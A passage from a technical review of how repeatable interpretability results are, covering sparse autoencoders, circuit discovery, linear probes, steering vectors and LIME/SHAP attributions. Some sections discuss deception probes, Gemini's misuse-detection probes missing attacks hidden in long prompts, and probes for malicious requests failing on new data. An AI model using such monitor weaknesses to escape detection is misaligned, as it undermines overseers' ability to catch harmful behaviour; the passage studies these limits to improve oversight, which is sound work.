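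Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on large weights (weight regularization) to the SAE's training objective. On Pythia-70M, the share of active features that passed the strict matching test across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But roughly 90% of the features died during training, leaving 1,699 active features, compared with 16,384 in the unpenalised SAE. The number of shared features therefore rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not compare their penalised SAE with one trained at that size from the start.

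They also tested steering by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations and checking whether the text changed as expected from the feature's description. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. However, they excluded 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE because those features had no valid description. Counting them as failures would lower the penalised SAE's rate to 8%.

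**Identifiable SAEs.** Two SAEs with identical dictionaries can still represent the same token with different feature activations. Suppose a dictionary has directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. The point (1, 1) can then be written as the first and third features at strength 1 each, or as the second alone at strength 1.41. Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen in general, so they measure the stability of the activations separately from that of the dictionary.

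Their remedy starts with AbsTopK, which allows negative feature strengths so that one feature can cover two opposite directions. Their identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds to AbsTopK a penalty that keeps features used together from overlapping. A further version, iSAE-ME, computes the strengths in several steps instead of one. The table shows the results on Pythia-160M. Its last column is the Jaccard index between the sets of features that two runs activate for the same token.

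| SAE | Reconstruction error | Average cosine between dictionaries | Jaccard index of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The simplest change gave the most stable readings but increased reconstruction error by about 7%. The full iSAE was also more stable than TopK. iSAE-ME reconstructed best but was the least stable of the four on a real model, although it had been almost perfectly repeatable on artificial data, with a Jaccard index of up to 0.997.

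Gerasimov and colleagues combined features from SAEs trained with different seeds, removed near-duplicates and estimated how often each remaining feature reappears across runs. They then built a new 16,384-feature SAE from the most repeatable features and trained it briefly. It reconstructed about as well as a standard SAE and remained competitive on standard SAE benchmarks. An SAE built the same way from the least repeatable features reconstructed much worse.

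The main drawback of pooling is that it requires training several SAEs to obtain one. Further training also made some of the pooled features less repeatable again, which suggests that the less stable directions help with reconstruction. Pooling can produce a dictionary that depends less on a single seed, but it selects for features that recur, so it may discard real features that are rarely learned.

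## Do two analyses of one model find the same circuit?

Two circuit analyses of the same model usually agree only in part. Analysts who draw new prompts but keep all their settings tend to recover many of the same edges. Changing to different but equally defensible settings can produce circuits that share almost nothing and support contradictory descriptions of the model. Most circuit methods involve no training, so these differences come from the prompts and from how the analyst scores edges and decides which to keep.

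### From prompts to a circuit

Most of the evidence comes from three simple tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the earlier example, the model has to work out that John gave the drink to Mary. In subject-verb agreement, it chooses a singular or plural verb. In Greater-Than, it completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe circuit discovery as an estimate made from a sample of prompts. The usual procedure has four steps:

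1. The analyst writes pairs of prompts. The clean prompt calls for the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt changes a detail that the answer depends on, for example by making Anne the person who gives the drink.
2. The analyst replaces edge signals one at a time, as described earlier. The resulting change in the behaviour, such as the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", is the edge's score for this pair.
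3. The analyst averages each edge's scores over all the pairs.
4. A selection rule keeps some of the edges, such as the 200 with the largest averages.

The score in step 2 is

$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) = Y(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

where $x$ and $x_{\text{corr}}$ are the clean and corrupted prompts, $M_e$ is the signal on edge $e$, and $Y$ is the measured behaviour. If the preference for "Mary" is 3.0 in the clean run and 2.4 after the replacement, the edge scores −0.6.

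GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Exact scores take two runs per edge for each pair, so 100 pairs would take about 6.5 million runs. Analysts therefore use approximations. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an edge's signal by the slope of the behaviour with respect to that signal, which a program can compute for all edges at once. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and the clean input.

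Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for GPT-2 small and found that they vary from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its mean (a CV near 0.5). This variation is real, because an edge can matter more for one sentence than for another, but it causes error in step 3, when the analyst estimates an average from a limited sample. With EAP, the CV was often above 1, so the approximation adds more noise.

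Selection can turn small errors in the averages into large differences between circuits. Suppose an analyst keeps 20 edges. Ten are clearly important, and the other ten come from a group of 20 with nearly equal scores. If noise determines which of that group are kept, two analyses will share the ten important edges and about five of the others. The two circuits then have 15 edges in common out of 25 in their union, a Jaccard index of 0.6, even though no edge's score changed much.

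### New prompts, same settings

To measure this effect, Méloux and colleagues repeated the EAP-IG procedure after changing the prompts in three ways. In bootstrap resampling, they drew 100 new datasets from the original one with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They also generated new datasets for the same task, and they paraphrased the prompts. The table shows the mean Jaccard index between the resulting circuits. Llama-3.2-1B is a Meta model with about a billion parameters, and the Instruct version was trained further to follow instructions.

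| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
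| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| **Mean** | | **0.561** | **0.790** | **0.799** |

The perfect scores for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement mean little, because nearly all the settings the researchers tried for that model and task gave a circuit with a single edge. That row is also the only one that reaches 0.8 under bootstrap resampling, the level Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable. The bootstrap mean of the other rows is 0.50.

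The bootstrap result is puzzling because resampling is supposed to imitate collecting new data, so the two should give similar agreement. Méloux and colleagues conclude that individual edges fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism is more robust. But on IOI, the Llama-3.2-1B circuits from the bootstrap runs gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for those from new datasets. Such a large gap suggests that the two experiments differed in more than the sampling method, so the 0.561 may not be a fair estimate of what a second team with its own prompts would find.

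Agreement seems higher when the analyst selects whole components instead of edges. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran EAP-IG on models from six families, with three samples of prompts for each. The components were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feedforward layers. The mean Jaccard index was between 0.80 and 0.92 for every model and task.

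Much of that overlap would occur by chance, however. In Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit contained 371 of 528 components, or 70%. Two random selections of 70% would share 49% of all components and together cover 91%, giving an index of 0.54. In GPT-2 small, two random circuits of 200 edges would have an index of about 0.003. An index of 0.8 for components is therefore weaker evidence that a method is repeatable than the same index for edges.

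### A more accurate edge score

Some of the noise comes from a flaw in EAP-IG that Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identified and corrected. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted to the clean version in $K$ equal steps. It averages the slope over these steps and multiplies the result by the total change in the edge's signal:

$$I_{\text{IG}} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}(x^k)$$

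Here $a^k$ is the signal after step $k$, $x^k$ is the input at that point, and $M$ is the measured behaviour. The formula gives every step equal weight, although the signal may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in another. Wu and colleagues' method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies each slope by the change in the signal during that step:

$$I_{\text{Cond}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}(x^k)\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

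An example adapted from their proof shows how EAP-IG can rank two edges wrongly. The signal on edge A rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3. The behaviour responds with a slope of 1 in the first and third steps and 0 in the second, so the edge's true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 0.67. The signal on edge B rises by 1 in each of the three steps, always with a slope of 1/3, so its true effect is 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise by the average slope, which gives A a score of 5/3 × 2/3, or 1.11, and B a score of 1, so it ranks the less important edge first. CEAP gives the true effects, 0.67 and 1. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when their effects simply add up. Effects in real networks do not, so the proof does not guarantee a correct ranking in an LLM.

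To test whether CEAP makes circuits more repeatable, researchers drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits from each pair of samples. They used two sizes of GPT-2 and two sizes of Pythia on all three tasks. Circuits from different samples agreed more closely with CEAP than with EAP-IG, or about equally, and the two methods needed similar amounts of computation. But CEAP circuits did not consistently reproduce the model's behaviour better.

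### One task, several circuits

Better scores do not make two analyses agree if they test different versions of a task and the model handles those versions with different components. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 subject-verb prompts built from several sentence templates and found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They also found different circuits for different templates with IOI prompts and in a second model, Pythia-160M.

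This seems to contradict the mean of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrasing because the two studies measured different things. That mean covers only IOI and Greater-Than, since Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. Wu and colleagues' subject-verb templates also differ in grammar as well as wording. After "The teachers from the cities", the verb agrees with the first noun, while after "The teachers that the parent", it agrees with the second. A model could reasonably use different components for these two structures.

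Averaging can also hide differences between templates. Suppose one edge scores 1 on template A and 0 on template B, and another edge does the reverse. In a large dataset split evenly between the templates, each edge averages about 0.5, so both enter the circuit every time, although the model never uses them together. Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets, so their circuits could be stable even if individual prompts relied on different edges.

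A circuit found on one kind of sentence may fail on another. Wu and colleagues found one circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and another for "The teachers the parent". The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model gave the correct verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the incorrect form. The difference was 0.07 with only that prompt's own circuit active. With only the first prompt's circuit active, it was −0.22, so the incorrect form was more probable. This single pair was chosen to illustrate the problem and does not show how often such reversals happen.

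Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in countless ways. They also tested whether models trained to have few nonzero weights use one circuit per task. These sparse models did not do so on a task about closing quotation marks in Python code. Their circuits for different templates had a mean overlap of 0.31 to 0.34, compared with about 0.37 in two ordinary models.

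### Same model, different settings

An analyst must also choose an approximation, a way to average, a replacement for the removed signals and a cutoff. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of these choices on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. On Greater-Than, one combination produced a 10-edge circuit that shared only three edges with the 28-edge typical circuit, a Jaccard index of 0.086. The two circuits matched the full model about equally well, differing from it on 20% and 19% of inputs, so an analyst could not have chosen between them by checking each against the model.

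When the researchers created corrupted inputs by adding random noise to GPT-2 small's representation of the words, the selected edges also changed with the amount of noise.

Some edges recur across analyses, but very few appear in nearly all of them. Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once and produced 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. The most common edge appeared in 92% of the circuits, but only a handful appeared in more than 80%.

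In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether such differences change what an analyst would report. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how the systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would submit compatible descriptions. The study covers GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Mahale listed options for seven analysis choices, taking every option from a published implementation, and fixed the plan before running the main analysis. A specification consists of one option for each of the seven choices.

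The plan contained 18,480 specifications, but one of the seven scoring objectives crashed in the software library, leaving 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that passed the selection rule. A fixed program then converted each circuit into a statement about which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how many components take part (sparse, moderate or distributed).

The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The two most common contradicted each other about the same model doing the same task. One, from 41.1% of the circuits, was that the behaviour came from early layers and many components. The other, from 28.5%, was that it came from late layers and few components.

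The circuits themselves had a mean Jaccard index of 0.14, and the median pair shared 4% of its edges. Differences in size explain part of the low overlap. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000, so roughly 18% of pairs combined a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one. Such a pair cannot have an index above 0.001, even if the small circuit lies entirely inside the large one.

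Mahale therefore removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of edges. The dominant layers still differed in 27.1% of pairs. This is a fairer measure of contradiction than 73.2%, but it includes many very large circuits, whose statements could hardly differ. The statement was the same for all 2,692 circuits with 5,000 edges or more. Among circuits of equal size with 2,000 edges or fewer, the full statement differed in 34 to 58% of pairs, depending on size.

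Mahale also calculated how much disagreement would remain if all analysts standardised one choice and left the others open.

| Choice that analysts standardise | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 59.4% |
| What replaces the removed signals | 70.1% |
| Scoring objective | 70.2% |
| Selection threshold | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
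| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

The choice of metric has the largest effect on whether two analyses find the same circuit. For example, sufficiency measures how much of the behaviour remains when only the circuit is active, while comprehensiveness measures how much disappears when the analyst removes the circuit. Two analysts can reasonably prefer different metrics because they measure different properties of the circuit.

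The seed, which determines the sample of prompts, makes almost no difference in this table. That does not contradict the bootstrap results, because analysts who share a seed still differ in everything else, and those differences already make them disagree. The table does not measure how often two analysts would disagree if only their seeds differed. The statements are also coarse, so edges can change without changing the dominant layers.

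When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the full statement differed in 27.5% of pairs for discovered circuits and 42.3% for the random circuits used as a baseline. Circuit discovery therefore finds something systematic, though not enough to prevent frequent contradictions. Pooling all sizes makes discovered circuits look less stable than random ones, whose statements differed in only 67.7% of pairs. This happens because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every component of GPT-2 small and so always gives the same statement.

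The exact percentages depend on which specifications survived the selection rule. Nearly all those that used comprehensiveness produced a circuit, compared with 22% of those that used sufficiency, so comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the circuits instead of the planned 25%. The study also covers only one small model and one task. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared. The results are strong evidence that defensible settings can lead to contradictory reports, but they give little evidence of how often this would happen with a large model.

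### Keeping only the components that recur

One response is to run the discovery method many times and report only what it finds consistently. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) deletes random examples from the dataset, finds a circuit with the remaining ones, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component that appears in more than a set share of the runs, such as 95%, and excludes one that is absent from more than that share. It abstains on the rest, which also stay out of the final circuit.

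This procedure comes with a mathematical guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, the decisions to include or exclude a component would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to $r$ examples, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

Here $\tau$ is the required share of runs and $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deleting each example. For image models, $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, so the guarantee covers a single change. For Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, $\tau = 0.9$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.99$ give $r = 50$, but that dataset had only 100 prompts, so each run used one prompt on average.

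The resulting circuits are also smaller. On IOI, a certified circuit needed 12.9% of GPT-2 small's edges to answer every test prompt correctly, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG. Because the program can reuse most of its calculations, 1,000 runs on an image model took about 2.4 times as long as one.

Anani and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with 40 seeds on 100 classes of images and found a mean Jaccard index of 0.973. This is far higher than the other figures in this section, but the test was narrower because the dataset, the model and all the settings stayed the same. The seed only determined which examples each run deleted, and the votes from 1,000 runs hardly depend on that. The test also used an image model and individual neurons, not language tasks and edges.

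Neither the 0.973 nor the guarantee applies when analysts choose another metric or another way of replacing signals. Choices like these produced contradictory statements in Mahale's study. Certification also adds two settings, $\tau$ and $p_{\text{del}}$, which the researchers tuned separately for each language task. Certification handles an unlucky sample of prompts well, but two analysts could still certify different circuits.

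### Whether different circuits can compute the same thing

Low overlap would matter less if the circuits were alternative descriptions of one computation, or if the model had several sets of components that could each perform the task. In an earlier paper, Méloux and colleagues argued that circuits can be non-identifiable, meaning that several incompatible circuits may meet all the usual criteria, so even unlimited data would not single one out. They distinguish this from the instability they measured. Non-identifiability would produce instability, but so can small samples and rough approximations, which better methods could fix.

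Some results suggest that different circuits can perform equally well. Seth and colleagues compared six discovery methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had identified 15 important attention heads by hand. The EAP methods placed 60 to 67% of these heads among their 15 top components. CD-T placed none of them there and selected mostly feedforward layers. Yet the full CD-T circuit recovered 89% of the behaviour in one test and 100% in another, so analysts cannot infer from a good score that they have found the known mechanism.

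Mahale tested the objection by checking which IOI examples each circuit answered correctly. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, meaning that their agreement was barely above chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

That conclusion is sound for the whole collection but less informative about the circuits that work. The smallest circuits got only about 51% of examples right, so many of them probably do not perform the task. The largest got about 95% right, and a low kappa among them means only that their few errors fell on different examples. Two of these larger circuits could still use the same mechanism for the examples they both get right.

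Showing that two circuits behave alike is also hard, because the result depends on what replaces the rest of the model. For IOI in Gemma 2 2B, Seth and colleagues' circuit recovered 100% of the behaviour when the other components received signals from the corrupted prompt, but only 24% when those signals were set to zero. Scores for single prompts are even less dependable. The usual measure divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, so it can become very large when the full model's effect is close to zero. For one prompt, Wu and colleagues report an error of 0.27 with 31 edges and about 80 with a larger circuit. They attribute such extremes to the division, not to a failure of the circuit.

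How much the objection helps depends on what the analyst claims. If the claim is that a set of components is enough to produce a behaviour, finding a second set that also produces it doesn't contradict the claim. But if a safety team disables the circuit it found for a harmful behaviour, and another set of components can also produce that behaviour, the behaviour may continue, and the team would not have known this from its first analysis.

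## How repeatable are probes, steering vectors and input attributions?

Researchers use SAEs and circuits to try to describe how a model works inside. Three simpler tools have narrower purposes. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label, such as "deceptive" or "honest", from a model's activations. A steering vector is a direction that an engineer adds to the activations to change the model's behaviour. An input attribution scores how much each word or pixel contributed to an output. Google already runs probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind them.

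Each tool produces a direction or a ranking, which can be used for a task such as catching harmful requests or making a model less sycophantic. When researchers repeat the work, the direction or ranking can change a lot while performance on the task barely changes, or the reverse.

### Why equally accurate probes point in different directions

A linear probe computes $w \cdot x + b$ from an activation vector $x$ and predicts the label if the result is positive. Researchers often interpret the weight vector $w$ as the direction in which the model represents the concept. But the training data usually don't fully determine $w$. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes probes with 2,049 parameters trained on only 64 examples, so many different weight vectors could separate the two classes.

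Activations also vary far more along some directions than others, and weights along the flat directions hardly affect the probe's score. Suppose activations have a variance of 1 along one axis and 0.01 along a second. Probe A has weights (1, 3) and probe B has weights (1, −3). The cosine between them is −0.8, so they look almost opposite. Yet both scores depend mostly on the first axis, and across the data they have a correlation of 0.83. This correlation is a cosine weighted by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations:

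$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares the weighted and ordinary cosine for probes that detect untruthful statements. The activations had 8,192 dimensions, but fewer than 100 carried most of the variation. The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variance in how well probes worked outside their domain, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A low ordinary cosine is therefore weak evidence that two probes detect different things.

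In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured how much a direction depends on the training sample. They used pairs of messages, one pleased and one annoyed, in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They split the topics into two halves, averaged the difference between pleased and annoyed activations in each half, and compared the two averages. Across four models, the cosine similarity was 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. The weights of trained probes agreed less than these averages in all 23 comparisons.

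In the least repeatable case, with a cosine of 0.10, a probe at the same layer classified 62.5% of Yoruba messages correctly. This accuracy suggests that the activations contain information about sentiment, but not that using the probe gives stable results. Two probes that are each right 62.5% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on 53% of messages. Higher accuracy ensures more agreement, since two probes that are each right 98% of the time must agree on at least 96% of messages.

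A repeatable direction can also be the wrong one. Said and colleagues averaged one model's Yoruba activations over all tokens. At one layer, the direction they found had a split-half cosine of 0.94, but it was almost identical to the one that separates long messages from short ones (cosine 0.997).

### How much a probe's detection rate varies

For a given training set, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so the seed matters mainly through the choice of examples. Probes with hidden layers can settle on different solutions. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design with 100 seeds and measured a weighted error rate, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks. Using the seed that did best on validation data instead of the median seed typically lowered the error by only 0.003, while replacing the simplest linear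 probe with the best design lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025. This comparison doesn't measure how much harm an unlucky seed can do, and some designs varied so widely that the researchers plotted them separately.

The kind of text mattered much more than the seed. The simplest probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful request inside a huge prompt barely changes it. This probe missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks in very long prompts. The team's selected design, which takes the highest score over windows of ten tokens, missed 9% and 3% respectively. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious requests were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other datasets. Stable results across seeds therefore do not guarantee a stable detection rate after deployment.

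For deception probes, the largest source of variation in performance is the prompt used in training. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same factual statements with instructions to be either honest or deceptive, then trained 2,000 probes to tell the two conditions apart. They varied the instructions, facts, layers and tokens across probes, and scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random deceptive response above a random honest one. The table shows how much of the variance in AUC each choice explained.

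| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens averaged | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The 70.6% probably overstates the effect of wording alone, because the team's instructions differed in meaning as well as wording. Some targeted particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, and some were controls for behaviour that isn't deceptive. The choice of instructions still matters a lot. On a set of lies that models told under pressure, a probe trained with the default instructions had an AUC of 0.374, worse than guessing. The best alternative reached 0.697, though the researchers picked it using the test results.

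Rewording an instruction may change a probe less than adding one. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), truth probes trained on simple factual statements without an instruction were almost perpendicular to those trained with an instruction to judge correctness, but probes trained with differently worded instructions were closely aligned.

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that the variance of a concept's direction falls roughly in proportion to 1/N as the number of examples N grows. But *α-TCAV* (2026) warns that scores computed from such directions may not become more stable in the same way. One such score is the share of inputs for which a small step along the direction raises the model's output for a class. If the step barely changes the output for many inputs, a tiny change in the direction can turn a small rise into a small fall for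 all of them, which changes the score sharply.

### Steering works on average and reverses on some inputs

The most common way to make a steering vector starts with multiple-choice questions. Each question $x_i$ has one answer that shows the target behaviour, $y_i^+$, and one that does not, $y_i^-$. The vector is the average difference between the activations for the two answers:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\bigr]$$

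The engineer then adds $\lambda v$ to the activations while the model runs, where $\lambda$ sets the strength.

Early steering studies mostly reported average effects. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured effects on individual inputs from 40 datasets, using Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. The measure was how far steering raised the model's preference for the target answer over the alternative. In several datasets, steering lowered that preference for almost half of the inputs. Some of the variation came from the answer format. A vector could work better when the target answer was "Yes", or when it was option B, even though the training data contained each format equally often.

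*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found reversals for about a third of inputs across 36 datasets, with rates in individual datasets ranging from 3% to 50%. Reversals were rarer where the activation differences for the separate training questions pointed in similar directions. A reversal can be tiny, so steering did not necessarily change a third of the answers for the worse.

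Applying the same vector to the same prompt at the same strength shifts the model's preferences by the same amount each time, so these reversals are not measurement noise. The vector itself is also highly repeatable given enough data. When Braun and colleagues drew new samples of 200 to 500 questions, the resulting vectors had cosine similarities above 0.99, whereas vectors from 5 to 30 questions varied widely. An engineer can therefore reproduce the vector and its average effect without being able to predict its effect in a particular conversation.

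In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. Raising the strength to 8 steered nearly all of them, but often made the text incoherent or off topic. Results also differ between models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried three other steering methods on up to 36 models, and many models showed no improvement or got worse.

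Multiple-choice results may not carry over to ordinary text either. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) gives average scores for how strongly free-text answers showed three behaviours:

| Behaviour | Steered away | Not steered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

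Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal slightly reduced it, and steering in either direction increased hallucination.

### Different vectors can have similar effects

Braun and colleagues also built steering vectors from the same questions using seven types of prompt. Cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but their average effects were similar. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for general personas were about as effective as a vector built specifically to change sycophancy, although every persona vector was nearly perpendicular to it (absolute cosine below 0.17).

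Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation. For small steering strengths, the change in the model's output scores is approximately $\lambda J v$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the later layers respond to a change in the activations. If those layers ignore some direction $v_0$, then $J v_0 = 0$ and

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

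so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect, however different they look. No test of behaviour alone could identify one of them as the model's own direction for the concept.

Their experiments support this less strongly than the algebra does. They extracted two vectors for each of five traits, one from average differences in activations and one from the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet classifiers gave the resulting texts similar scores, differing on average by less than 0.27 standard deviations. But two vectors would also score alike if neither changed the text much. The classifier scores are also a coarse measure of behaviour, and the vectors were not interchangeable in their effect on the model's next-token scores. On the smaller of the two models, steering for formality moved the next-token scores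 by a distance of 43.7, and adding a random perpendicular direction to the vector moved them by another 40.9.

Averaging can also make a vector more stable than the parts it comes from. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors from circuits of SAE features. Between two random draws of examples, the circuits' edges had a Jaccard index of 0.58 to 0.77, while the vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. The reduction in toxic text also varied little, at 0.175 with a standard deviation of 0.011. However, two draws are too few to estimate the spread well.

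Steering vectors can point in similar directions without affecting behaviour. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that vectors from different datasets were moderately aligned in Qwen 3.5 9B, with cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, but had no effect on the model's behaviour.

### Random sampling in LIME and SHAP

LIME, a widely used attribution method, explains one prediction at a time. It divides the input into parts, such as words or image regions, and makes many copies with random parts hidden. It runs the model on every copy and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

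$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(g(z) - f(z)\bigr)^2$$

Here $z$ records which parts are visible, $f(z)$ is the real model's output, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution scores. A second run hides a different random selection of parts, so the coefficients change somewhat.

SHAP gives each part of an input its average contribution over all the orders in which the parts could be added. A 20-word sentence has about a million subsets of words, so practical versions use a random sample. Suppose a spam filter's score rises by 0.4 if an email contains "urgent", "immediately" or both. Averaged over all orders, the exact value is 0.2 for each word. With only four sampled orders, "urgent" may come first in three, which gives it 0.3 and "immediately" 0.1. The split is uneven in 62.5% of such samples, and the next run may reverse the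 ranking.

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran LIME repeatedly on a classifier of scanned documents, changing only how LIME divided the page into regions. The table gives the average rank correlation between runs and the score on an insertion test. The test reveals regions from the most to the least important, and the score is higher when the classifier's confidence rises quickly.

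| How LIME divides the page | Rank correlation between runs | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift (groups similar pixels) | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| SLIC (groups similar pixels) | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Boxes around printed text | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.59 |

The grid gave the most repeatable ranking, but the text boxes were better at finding regions that influenced the classifier. The divisions based on text and layout also revealed that the classifier partly relied on identification codes printed on the documents, a shortcut that pixel-based divisions often obscured.

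### Disagreement between attribution methods

Larger samples reduce the randomness within one method but do not make different methods agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers also compared six methods, including LIME and a sampled version of SHAP. In their lists of the 11 most important words for a news-article classifier, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. Random rankings of the words in a typical 44-word text would match about 2% of the time.

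Agreement depended heavily on which methods were compared and whether they scored image regions or single pixels. LIME and SHAP rankings had a correlation of 0.90 on images divided into regions. Two methods that score single pixels from the model's gradients had a correlation of 0.001.

Sampling noise explains little of this, because Krishna and colleagues used very large samples or kept adding samples until the scores settled. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many of the methods compute different quantities, so they need not agree. For example, some methods compare the input with a baseline that represents missing information. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) notes that a feature can matter with one baseline and not with another. On this view, a method is unstable only if it gives different results with the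 same settings.

That distinction is right for measuring reliability, but it does not help a user who has to choose which ranking to act on. Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolve disagreements. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either described an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they had no rule.

### Attributions on language models

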